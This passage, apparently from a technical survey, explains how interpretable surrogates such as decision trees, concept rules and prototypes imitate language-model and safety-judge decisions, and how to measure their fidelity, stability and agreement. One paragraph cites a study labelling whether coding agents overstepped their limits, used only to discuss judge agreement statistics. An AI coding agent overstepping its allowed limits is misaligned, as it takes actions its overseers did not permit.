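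They also proved that with enough samples the extracted tree approaches the one that greedy fitting would produce from unlimited data. This guarantee covers only sampling error, because the unlimited-data tree is still built greedily and limited in size, so it may approximate the target model poorly. As in TREPAN, the method also favours splitting leaves that many inputs reach.

The target models in 2017 took rows of numbers, which are easy to generate. A refund model takes a message, so someone has to turn each sampled row (12 days, 350 dollars, legal threat) into a plausible letter, and generated letters have the problems described in the previous section. They also cost more. Bringing the leaf of 60 legal threats up to 1,000 cases would take 940 new letters and, at five runs each, 4,700 calls to the model. This is probably worth the money for a region where a wrong prediction is expensive.

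### Rules over words

Decision trees need data in columns, and many text tasks have no structured source, such as an order system, to supply them. GELPE, from *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024), uses words as the columns. A local explanation method such as LIME scores the words in each text by their influence on the target model's answer, and GELPE keeps the most influential ones across the whole data set. Each text becomes a row of yes-or-no entries showing which of these words it contains. CART then fits a tree to the target model's answers, and each leaf becomes a rule.

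The result depends on the explanation method used to pick the words. Agiollo and colleagues ran seven methods on nine data sets and found that the results mostly differed on which words mattered. Words are also a crude guide to what a message means, since a phrase like "cut off" appears in both threats and recipes.

### Rules over concepts: CLoVE and GloVE

Gajcin and colleagues, at IBM, use concepts instead of words. CLoVE is the part of their method that explains single decisions, and GloVE is the part that merges the explanations. For the question about the heads of fish, which the judge wrongly labelled harmful, CLoVE works as follows:

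1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and condenses the arguments into short concepts, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless. The judge can't do this itself because it outputs only a label.
2. LIME finds the words that push the judge towards each verdict: "cut off" for harmful, "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. A language model acting as verifier discards any concept that these words don't support.
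4. The remaining concepts form a rule: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.

The verification is indirect because LIME measures the effect of words, and a language model then decides whether a concept fits those words. CLoVE doesn't test whether the verdict changes when the question is rewritten without its culinary context.

A data set of a thousand texts gives a thousand such rules. GloVE puts all their concepts into a graph, with one side for each verdict and a link between every supporting concept and the concepts it had to outweigh. It then repeatedly clusters similar concepts on the same side, asks a language model for several candidate labels for the cluster, and uses a separate tool, FactReasoner, to estimate the probability that each concept implies each label. It chooses the label that the most concepts imply and merges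 those concepts and their links into it.

Each remaining concept then becomes a rule. At the shop, one rule might be "refer IF legal threat DESPITE small amount, proof of purchase". Such a rule applies when the IF concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts are present. A legal threat about a large amount with no proof of purchase would need another rule.

Merging concepts loses detail. Gajcin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the final concepts follow from the original ones, but each round multiplies that bound by the FactReasoner threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, five rounds reduce the bound to 0.59 of its starting value.

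They tested both methods on two judges that screen text for harm, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. The table gives the fidelity of each set of rules:

| Data set | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
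| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

For Granite Guardian, concepts give much higher fidelity than words, with an average of 85% against 52%. For Llama Guard, the word-based GELPE has higher fidelity on five of the seven data sets and a slightly higher average, 80% against 78%.

Some of GELPE's figures, however, are less impressive than they look. On XSTest it matched Llama Guard 63% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.08, which suggests that it almost never identified the texts that Llama Guard labelled harmful. GloVE's F1 score there was 0.66. The highest figures in the table are for HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful prompts, so a rule that always answers "harmful" would probably do about as well.

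The FactReasoner step had a large effect on some data sets. Without it, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests, but rose from 93% to 100% on HarmBench. Fidelity to Llama Guard fell from 77% to 32% on SafeRLHF. The figures for the full method in this comparison differ from those in the table by up to nine points, probably because they come from separate runs, so the difference is a rough measure of how much the rules vary from one run to another.

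Gajcin and colleagues also found that altering the texts hurt the rules' accuracy less than the judges'. This is a fault in a surrogate, though they count it as a strength. When they added unrelated material around the OpenAIMod texts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points and the rules' rose by 4. Since the two had been about equally accurate before, they must disagree on roughly a third of the altered texts. The rules still predicted what the judge would have decided without the added material.

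Eighteen IBM employees, in two groups, read either GloVE's or GELPE's rules and predicted the judge's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference, though the GloVE group rated its rules as more useful. With about 90 predictions per group, the study could have missed a difference of ten points. But even 60% is not much better than a coin toss, so participants could read the rules without being able to predict well from them. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

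### Prototypes and classifiers on embeddings

A surrogate can also explain a decision by pointing to similar examples. In ProtoSurE, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, split a text into sentences, turn each sentence into an embedding, and compare it with a set of prototypes. The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences, and training then adjusts them. To make a prototype readable, they show the training sentence closest to it. The score for decision $c$ is

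$$s_c = \sum_i \sum_k w_{c,k} \cos(h_i, p_k)$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$, $p_k$ is prototype $k$, and $w_{c,k}$ is the learned weight of that prototype for that decision. In their example, a hotel guest writes that the room was spotless. The sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness with a weight of 0.95, which adds 0.87 to the score for "positive". Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45.

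The training objective mainly rewards agreement with the target model. Two smaller terms keep each prototype close to at least one real sentence and penalize overlap between prototypes.

Across four open language models and four data sets, average fidelity was 89.6%. It was highest on hotel reviews, at over 98% for three of the models, and lowest for Llama 3.2 3B on sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, at 70.2%. The method needs little data. On hotel reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, 128 labelled examples gave 96.5% fidelity and 1,024 gave 98.4%. The choice of embedding model changed the average by less than one point. ProtoSurE also uses signals from inside the target model about which words it relied on, but leaving these out lowered fidelity by less than one point, so the method should also be usable on closed models.

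The evidence on closed models themselves is weaker. When Wei and colleagues ran ProtoSurE on GPT-4o-mini and removed the sentences it rated as important, the model's probability for its answer dropped by 0.005, compared with an average of 0.19 for the open models. This drop was larger than with the alternative methods, but still close to zero.

The method's weak point for refunds is that it adds up sentences. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), lists among its limitations that the method ignores sentence order and assumes each sentence makes sense alone. If a customer writes "I bought it on 3 March" in one sentence and "it broke yesterday" in another, neither sentence gives the time since purchase. A sum also can't express a policy in which proof of purchase matters only above 200 dollars.

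The simplest option is to drop the prototypes and fit a small classifier directly to the embedding of the whole message. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of referral:

$$P(\text{refer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot e + b)}}$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $w$ holds several hundred weights and $b$ is a constant. The classifier runs almost as fast as a tree once the embedding has been computed. It can support prediction and monitoring, but it doesn't explain the language model's decisions because nobody can interpret the weights.

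### What a larger surrogate buys

More leaves, rules or prototypes usually raise fidelity but make the surrogate harder to read. In the hotel review test, increasing the number of prototypes from 10 to 40 raised fidelity from 96.7% to 98.0%, and increasing it to 100 added only 0.2 percentage points. The later version went up to 4,000 prototypes, which is too many to read through.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, found the same pattern with trees that hold a small linear formula in each leaf. In one simulation, trees built by the SLIM algorithm accounted for 96.3% of the variation in the target's predictions with about two leaves, 98.1% with seven and 99.1% with fourteen.

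In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model and a human analyst each built surrogates of 32 clinical risk models. The language model's surrogates were closer to the target in 28 cases, with about a third less error on average, but they were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. Whether 128 terms are still readable depends on the reader, but checking them takes an afternoon.

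The penalty $\lambda$ from the first section makes this choice explicit. If the shop measures error as the share of disagreements and size as the number of leaves, the original tree has a penalized error of $0.030 + 4\lambda$. The tree that separates legal threats has two more leaves and a penalized error of $0.024 + 6\lambda$. The larger tree is better when $\lambda$ is below 0.003, which means the shop requires a gain of less than 0.3 percentage points of fidelity for each extra leaf. The formula counts all disagreements equally, although those 0.6 points all come from customers who threaten to sue. If such errors are more serious than others, the shop has to give those cases more weight before fitting. When a large surrogate is necessary, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends publishing a short summary of the surrogate's rules alongside it.

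### Why the same data can give a different tree

Fitted trees are unstable. Two questions often have nearly the same gain, so changing a few cases in the sample can change which one comes first. Every later question depends on the first. If late customers have usually lost their receipts, the tree may start with the date in one sample and the receipt in another.

Bastani and colleagues measured this by extracting ten trees from the same diabetes model and counting how many corresponding nodes split on the same feature at the same threshold. With 2,000 samples per leaf, 52% did, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. More samples therefore helped, but a third of the splits still differed between trees.

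That count is strict, because it treats a threshold of 30 days and one of 31 as a complete mismatch. Herbinger and colleagues compare the resulting groups instead, using the Rand index:

$$RI = \frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs of cases that both trees put in the same leaf, and $n_{00}$ is the number that both put in different leaves. If the first question in the shop's tree shifts slightly and 100 of the 10,000 requests change sides, the old and new splits still have a Rand index of 0.98. Someone who wants to quote "30 days" in a report therefore needs the strict measure, because the Rand index can stay high when that number changes.

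Tree size also varies. In the same simulation, with each method at its middle setting, SLIM produced trees with 2 to 14 leaves over 100 repetitions, while CTree, which uses statistical tests, produced 10 to 15. When the target treated a few distinct subgroups differently, SLIM found the same four leaves every time, but CTree's trees varied widely.

Stability alone is a poor goal, because a surrogate that approves every refund request would never change but would disagree with the shop's model 30% of the time. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the most stable local surrogates were often too rigid to follow the target. A sensible check is to refit the tree on, say, 20 random resamples of the data and see which questions recur. The shop can report those as features of the model's policy and treat the others as one of several ways to describe it.

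### Choosing among them

Mairhöfer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, using 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets. Their target models were random forests, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models. No method was best in every case. When the target chose between categories, inTrees matched its predictions most closely on average, followed by CTree and an ordinary CART tree fitted to the forest's answers, though CART did best on the largest data sets. When the target gave a number, SLIM was closest on 23 of 28 data sets, but a plain linear formula was sometimes nearly as good and much easier to read. The linear formula's results are consistent with the hiring model in the previous section, whose scores were almost a sum of points.

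CTree and CART need only the language model's decisions, but inTrees takes its rules from inside a forest. To use it, the shop would first have to fit a forest to the decisions and then summarise it, with errors at both steps. Mairhöfer and colleagues left the stability of the explanations to future work. They also didn't tune the methods, so the rankings might change with other settings.

They also found that a surrogate can match the target's predictions while using different variables. In one simulation, RuleFit predicted best but shared few variables with the forest. As in the previous section, a refund tree that splits on the receipt instead of the date would fail as soon as late customers started keeping their receipts.

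The figures below come from different tasks and targets, so they show what each kind has achieved rather than a ranking.

| Kind | Size | Readability | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 5 to 9 splits in simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues | 91% of students found the part that applied to a patient group | 86 to 96% for TREPAN | 52 to 67% of nodes matched for Bastani and colleagues |
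| Rule list | About the same | 65% on the matching question | Below trees in both tests by Bastani and colleagues | Not compared |
| Concept rules (GloVE) | One rule per merged concept | 60% correct predictions | 57 to 98% | Up to 9 points between reported results |
| Prototypes (ProtoSurE) | 10 to 4,000 prototypes | Each has an example sentence | 70 to 99% | Under 1 point between embedding models |
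| Classifier on embeddings | Several hundred weights | None | Depends on the task | Not compared |

The two student figures come from a test by Bastani and colleagues with 46 graduate students in machine learning. The students answered more questions correctly with the tree than with the rule list, even though the tree was much larger. The list was harder to use because its rules apply in order, so a reader has to check that the first five don't apply before using the sixth.

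For the shop, which has good columns, a small tree is the obvious start, but an embedding classifier is still worth fitting for comparison. If the classifier matches the model on 99% of new requests and the tree does so on only 97%, the messages contain something that the columns leave out, and the requests that only the classifier gets right are the place to look for it. All of these surrogates imitate one decision at a time, so an agent that acts over many steps needs a different kind of surrogate, such as the Markov chains in the later section on prediction and monitoring.

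## Measuring agreement between the surrogate and the model

The shop should test its tree on requests that it did not use to fit the tree, because a surrogate can memorise quirks of its training cases. Suppose it collects another 10,000 requests, runs the model five times on each as before, and compares the majority answers with the tree's. A tree with four leaves has little room to memorise anything, so its fidelity is 97% again, although the errors fall slightly differently:

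| | Tree approves | Tree refers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 6,890 | 110 | 7,000 |
| Model refers | 190 | 2,810 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,080 | 2,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 190 referrals that the tree misses, 80 are again requests with a legal threat.

### Raw agreement, kappa and recall

Raw agreement is the fidelity of the first section, (6,890 + 2,810)/10,000, or 97%. Some of it would arise by chance. If someone shuffled the tree's answers at random among the requests, the tree and the model would still both approve 0.70 × 0.708 of them and both refer 0.30 × 0.292, which adds up to 58.3%. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the surrogate covers:

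$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.970 - 0.583}{1 - 0.583} \approx 0.93$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives a kappa of 1, and shuffled answers give about 0.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 language models judge which of two chatbot answers was better. On one data set, MT-Bench, raw agreement with human judges exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement doesn't fully explain the gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common answers gives a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, and if kappa includes them, the two scores describe different sets of cases.

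Of the 3,000 cases the model refers, the tree also refers 2,810, so its recall on referrals is 94%. Its recall on approvals is 98%. The tree misses a referral about four times as often as it misses an approval, a difference that the other two scores don't show. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, here 96%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that kappa suits two raters of equal standing, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when one rater is known to be right. Their paper is about judges that detect rule violations, but the argument fits surrogates well, because when the shop measures fidelity, the model's decision is the right answer by definition.

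The two recalls also show how far the shop can trust the tree's totals. If the model refers a share $x$ of requests, the tree refers

$$y = r_R\,x + (1 - r_A)(1 - x)$$

where $r_R$ and $r_A$ are the recalls on referrals and approvals. A change in $x$ therefore appears in $y$ multiplied by $r_R + r_A - 1$, which is 0.92 for the shop. If a new mix of requests raises the model's referral rate from 30% to 40%, the tree will show a rise of about 9 points, provided that both recalls stay the same. They may not, if the new mix contains more legal threats.

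### What a constant answer would score

A surrogate that approves everything agrees with the shop's model on 70% of requests. The tree's 97% is much better than that. At another shop, where the model approves 97% of requests, approving everything would score 97%:

| Surrogate | Share the model approves | Raw agreement | Kappa | Recall on referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's tree | 70% | 97% | 0.93 | 94% |
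| Always approve | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| Always approve | 97% | 97% | 0 | 0% |
| Catches 200 of 300 referrals, refers 200 other requests | 97% | 97% | 0.56 | 67% |

The last two surrogates have the same fidelity, but only one has learned anything about referrals. Its recall is also less certain than the tree's, because testing on 300 referrals gives a sampling error of about five percentage points either way, compared with one point for 3,000.

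A judge that always gives the same answer can have higher accuracy than judges that detect many violations. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that screened 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke the rules. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but a judge that cleared every response would have scored 92%. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%, and the judge that cleared everything would score 50%.

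Data sets made up almost entirely of harmful prompts, such as the two on which the concept rules of Gajcin and colleagues did best, need the same check. The F1 score doesn't help there if it is computed for the "harmful" class. When a judge calls 97% of prompts harmful, a surrogate that always answers "harmful" gets an F1 of 0.98. A fidelity figure should therefore be reported with the percentage of cases in which the target makes its most common decision.

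Kappa can also reverse the ranking given by raw agreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that label whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. They agreed on 82.3% of one group of cases and 80.8% of another, but the kappas were 0.35 and 0.42. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 73% in the first group and 67% in the second.

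### When one decision is very rare

Kappa can be low for a rare decision even when the surrogate's recall is high. Suppose a model refers 10 of 10,000 requests, and a surrogate catches 9 of them but also refers 100 of the other 9,990. Its recall is 90% on referrals and 99% on approvals, yet its kappa is only 0.15. Whether that score is too harsh depends on the use. The surrogate would suit someone who wants to see nearly every referral in advance and is happy to check 109 requests. But it would be a poor way to estimate the number of referrals, because its count is about eleven times the true number, an error that the balanced accuracy of 94% doesn't reflect.

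Kappa can even fall below zero while raw agreement is high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares language-model judges with human labels on whether coding agents overstepped their limits. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and slightly less than zero on two others. The explanation offered is that some violations are so rare that a few disagreements push agreement below what chance would give. That is correct, but the low scores are more than a quirk of the formula. If $a$ and $d$ are the shares of cases that both raters flag and both clear, and $b$ and $c$ are the shares that only one of them flags, then

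$$p_o - p_e = 2(ad - bc)$$

When violations are rare, $b$ and $c$ are small and $d$ is close to 1, so a negative kappa means that the judge and the people flagged almost none of the same cases, and nearly all their agreement was on cases that neither flagged. With so few violations, though, we can't tell whether the judge is bad at spotting them or the result is due to chance.

For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected scores. The shop can also publish the four counts in its table, since readers can use them to compute every measure discussed so far in this section.

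### Agreement with a model it never saw

A surrogate fitted to a different model is a harder baseline to beat than a constant answer, because two models that are usually right will often agree even if neither copies the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three unrelated classifiers that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of cases. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. The middle one therefore looks like a better copy of the best classifier than the weakest does, even though neither is a copy.

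Stanton and colleagues studied distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Distillation often makes the student more accurate, but the student can still disagree with its teacher on many inputs. People had taken the improvement as a sign that the student learns what the teacher has learned. On photographs in 100 categories, the best of many training recipes produced a student that matched its teacher on only 86% of test images. Students trained on a different teacher often matched the first teacher nearly as well.

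The disagreement came mostly from problems in training. Small size mattered less, because students with exactly the same design as their teacher also fell well short of full agreement. In one experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement came close to 100% only when the student's starting weights were already more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's.

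The problem depends on the task. In the same study, students matched their teachers on over 99% of handwritten digits, and Wei and colleagues' prototype surrogates later came close to that rate on hotel reviews. Decision trees also learn differently from neural networks, so the training problem doesn't directly apply to them.

The comparisons do carry over. If the shop's tree had low fidelity even on the requests used to fit it, the tree would be too small or the table would lack a column. High fidelity on those requests but low fidelity on new ones would suggest that the tree had memorised its training cases, or that the new requests were of a different kind.

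The shop can also fit a second tree to another language model's decisions on the same requests, then test that tree against the shop's own model. If the second tree scores 96%, most of the first tree's 97% reflects how any sensible model handles a refund request. The first tree would still be good for estimating staff time, but of little use for telling the two models apart.

### The noise ceiling

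The target model doesn't always agree with itself, which limits how well any surrogate can agree with it. Suppose that on every request the model gives its less common answer with probability $e$. Two runs differ when exactly one of them gives that answer, so the rate at which they differ is

$$d = 2e(1-e), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

A perfect surrogate, one that always predicts the model's majority answer, disagrees with a single run whenever that run gives the less common answer, which happens with probability $e$. If two runs differ on 2% of requests, $e$ is 1.01%, so the perfect surrogate agrees with a single run about 99% of the time. This maximum agreement rate is called the noise ceiling.

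The calculation assumes that all requests are equally noisy. Suppose instead that the model picks between two decisions with equal probability on 4% of requests and always gives the same decision on the rest. Two runs still differ on 2% of requests, but the perfect surrogate now also disagrees with a single run on 2%, so the ceiling is 98%. All other patterns of noise give ceilings between this one and the one calculated earlier.

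Real noise seems to be concentrated in a few inputs, which puts the ceiling closer to the lower figure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 7.9% at temperature 0. All the flips came from 7 of the 29 questions, and on one question the rate was 50%.

The ceiling also has to be measured on the model in question. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports two runs of fourteen models on the same 294 queries. Overall, 5.4% of the results changed between runs, but Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, or 11%. Two runs give only a weak estimate, because a temporary fault in the service during one of them would look just like randomness in the model.

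The shop already has five runs of each request. When the runs split four to one, 4 of the 10 pairs differ, and when they split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Averaging this share over all requests gives $d$.

Norman and colleagues use a more direct measure, self-consistency, which is how often single runs match the majority answer across all runs. It comes out slightly too high because each run is counted in the majority it is compared with. If a model picks between two answers at random with equal probability, the majority answer from five runs matches 69% of those runs on average, but only half of later runs.

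The shop's 97% is the tree's agreement with the model's majority answers. In live use the model answers each request only once, and if 1% noise is spread evenly across requests, the tree would match about 96% of those answers. A one-percentage-point drop when the tree goes live therefore doesn't mean the model has changed.

Some researchers divide agreement by the ceiling to remove the effect of noise, but this corrected score can rise because the model has become less predictable. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measures whether tool-using agents act the same way when the language of the task changes. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 left agreement across languages almost unchanged at about 0.66. But the ceiling, which is the model's agreement with itself, fell from 0.91 to 0.76, so the corrected score rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Reporting agreement and the ceiling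 separately avoids mistaking such a rise for an improvement.

A high ceiling also doesn't mean the decisions are good. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position, regardless of content. A faithful surrogate of such a judge would have to reproduce this bias.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

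All these measures compare answers. *Surrogate Fidelity*, by researchers at Meta, also compares what the answers depend on. Its surrogates are other language models, but its method would work for a tree too.

The researchers gave eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini) 3,270 passages from a data set called BoolQ, each with a true-or-false question. For each question they recorded the model's log-odds,

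$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

which is positive when the model leans towards "true" and larger when it is surer. Prediction agreement between two models is the $r^2$, or squared correlation, of their log-odds over all questions.

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, 27,516 deletions in all, and recorded how far $\ell$ moved each time. This movement is the sentence's attribution. If deleting a sentence makes the log-odds fall sharply, the sentence was pushing the model towards "true". Attribution agreement is the $r^2$ of these movements between two models. The table shows medians over the 55 possible pairs of models:

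| Questions included | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

On the full set, prediction agreement was higher than attribution agreement for every pair. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution agreement to 0.168. Across seven test settings, including three other data sets, prediction agreement was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons. The researchers conclude that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons.

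The lower rows of the table show why the two columns are not directly comparable. Two models that usually answer correctly both have high log-odds on the "true" questions and low log-odds on the "false" ones. These two clusters produce a high $r^2$ even if the models' confidence within each cluster is barely related. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, prediction agreement is 0.66 overall but 0.42 and 0.35 within the clusters. Much of the 0.718 is therefore agreement on the correct answer. A deletion compares a question with a shortened version of itself, so the difference between the clusters cancels out.

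Noise explains little of the low attribution agreement, however. The researchers ran every model five more times to find the noise ceiling, the highest agreement that noise allows. If $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the correlations of each model's attributions with its own repeat run, the ceiling is $\rho_S\rho_T$. Even for the noisiest pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it is 0.953 × 0.958, or 0.913. Dividing every pair's agreement by its ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455.

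Attributions can also agree partly because of the prompt's structure. Shuffling them among sentences that played the same part in the prompt, on questions where the models had given the same answers, still left an $r^2$ of 0.175. This baseline came from the question itself, since deleting it moves every model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, the baseline was 0.017 and the observed agreement was 0.404. The models share some of their reasons, but far fewer than they would if their attributions differed only because of noise.

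The reason a surrogate agrees with the model matters only on new inputs, which combine facts in ways the tested inputs did not. For example, if the shop starts emailing receipts to everyone, the refund tree that splits on the receipt instead of the date will approve all 2,000 late requests, while the model will still refer 1,900 of them. Fidelity will fall by 18 points, although neither the tree nor the model has changed.

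In another experiment in the study, the researchers tested changed inputs by replacing the instructions at the top of the prompt with ten alternatives and asking 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still agreed closely in their log-odds, with an $r^2$ of 0.84. But the shifts that the new instructions caused in the two models had an $r^2$ of only 0.095, so one model's shifts barely predicted the other's. This may be partly because the shifts were small. In a related test, new instructions left about 90% of decisions unchanged.

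The shop can run a similar test on its tree by changing one fact, such as the date or the receipt, in each of several hundred requests and rerunning both the tree and the model. Most edits won't change the model's decision, so a tree whose decision never changed would still score well on raw agreement. A better measure is the percentage of edits changing the model's decision that also change the tree's.

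Averages over all questions also hide large differences in agreement. The researchers measured how often Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o relied most on the same sentence of the passage. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the two models matched 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On that same third, guessing would have matched 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict where the two models matched.

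Even in that top third, Qwen was a poor guide to other models' mistakes. When one of the six hosted models gave the same wrong answer as Qwen, the two relied on the same sentence 66 to 80% of the time. This fell to 40 to 49% when the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right.

### Agreement outside the tested inputs

An earlier study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024), measured what happens to a simplified model when the inputs change. The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([])[]". The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The researchers then simplified each network's second attention layer, which finds the earlier bracket that still needs closing. In one version, they compressed the numbers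 this layer works with to as few as four dimensions.

On bracket patterns that appeared in the training data, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On patterns missing from the training data, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new patterns.

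A surrogate can also be more accurate than the original model. In another version, the researchers restricted the layer's attention to one earlier bracket. This version matched the original well on new patterns, but was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than in training. Good fidelity on one kind of new input therefore doesn't guarantee good fidelity on another.

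The researchers found a similar loss in larger networks that had learned to complete Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The loss was greatest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component cut agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. The researchers saw no loss on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because code offers other clues to which bracket comes next.

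Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The compression used only familiar data, so it may have dropped information the network uses on unfamiliar data. It may also have lost features that are faint in the network's activations but that the network uses for harder inputs. More varied data would help with the first cause but not necessarily with the second.

These were small networks, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. A decision tree replaces the whole model, so there is little reason to expect it to be more reliable. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the unsolved problems in their 2026 survey.

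As in these experiments, the shop can test on more than a random sample. It can fit the tree without a whole category of goods, such as electronics, and then test it on that category alone. If fidelity is 97% on the random sample and 88% on electronics, 88% is the better guess for a category the shop does not sell yet.

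## Finding rare cases where the surrogate is wrong

The shop's tree agrees with the model on 97.0% of requests. That figure combines 97.8% agreement on the 9,900 requests without a legal threat and 20% agreement on the 100 with one. Overall fidelity is an average over regions, weighted by their size. If region $r$ contains a share $s_r$ of the inputs and the surrogate's fidelity there is $F_r$, then

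$$F = \sum_r s_r F_r$$

For the shop this is 0.99 × 0.978 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.970. A region with 1% of the inputs can't lower the total by more than one percentage point, even if the surrogate gets every case in it wrong. Rearranging the formula gives the worst fidelity that a region could have:

$$F_r \geq 1 - \frac{1-F}{s_r}$$

If overall fidelity is 97%, fidelity must be at least 94% in any region that contains half the requests, and at least 70% in any region that contains a tenth. In a region that contains 3% or less, it could be zero. Even a tree with 99% overall fidelity could disagree with the model on every legal threat.

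### Why small regions get lost

One cause is the minimum leaf size. With a minimum of 200 cases, the shop's 100 legal threats can't have a leaf of their own. Collecting more requests helps only slowly, because the tree's earlier splits put 60 of the threats in one leaf and 40 in another. The shop would need about 33,000 requests for the larger group to reach 200 and 50,000 for the smaller. If the minimum is a percentage of the data, collecting more requests doesn't help, because the minimum grows with the data.

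Another cause is the weighting by group size in CART's gain, which for two possible decisions simplifies to

$$\text{gain} = 2s(1-s)(p_1 - p_0)^2$$

where $s$ is the region's share of the cases, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the referral rates inside and outside it. Even if the model referred every request in a 1% region and approved all the others, the gain would be below 0.02, less than a tenth of what the date question gains.

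The threat question is more useful further down the tree. Among recent requests for 200 dollars or less, the model refers very few apart from the threats, so the question would remove about 40% of the remaining impurity. Whether the tree includes it there depends on the limits on leaf size and depth. The shop can also enter each legal threat 20 times in the table, which raises their share to 17% and the question's gain at the top of the tree from 0.005 to 0.07. The copies add no new information, and the shop must still measure fidelity on requests in their natural proportions.

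None of this helps if the table has no column that marks the region. The shop can tell these causes apart by adding the column and refitting the tree with smaller leaves, but somebody must first suspect that threats matter.

### Where the target model makes mistakes

A surrogate can also match the target model less often on cases that the target model gets wrong. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, fine-tuned a small language model separately for each of six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam or sarcasm. They summarised each classifier as a rule that adds up 16 signals read from inside the network. On average, the rules matched 88.8% of the classifiers' decisions. On the 281 test cases where a classifier was wrong, they matched only 66.2%.

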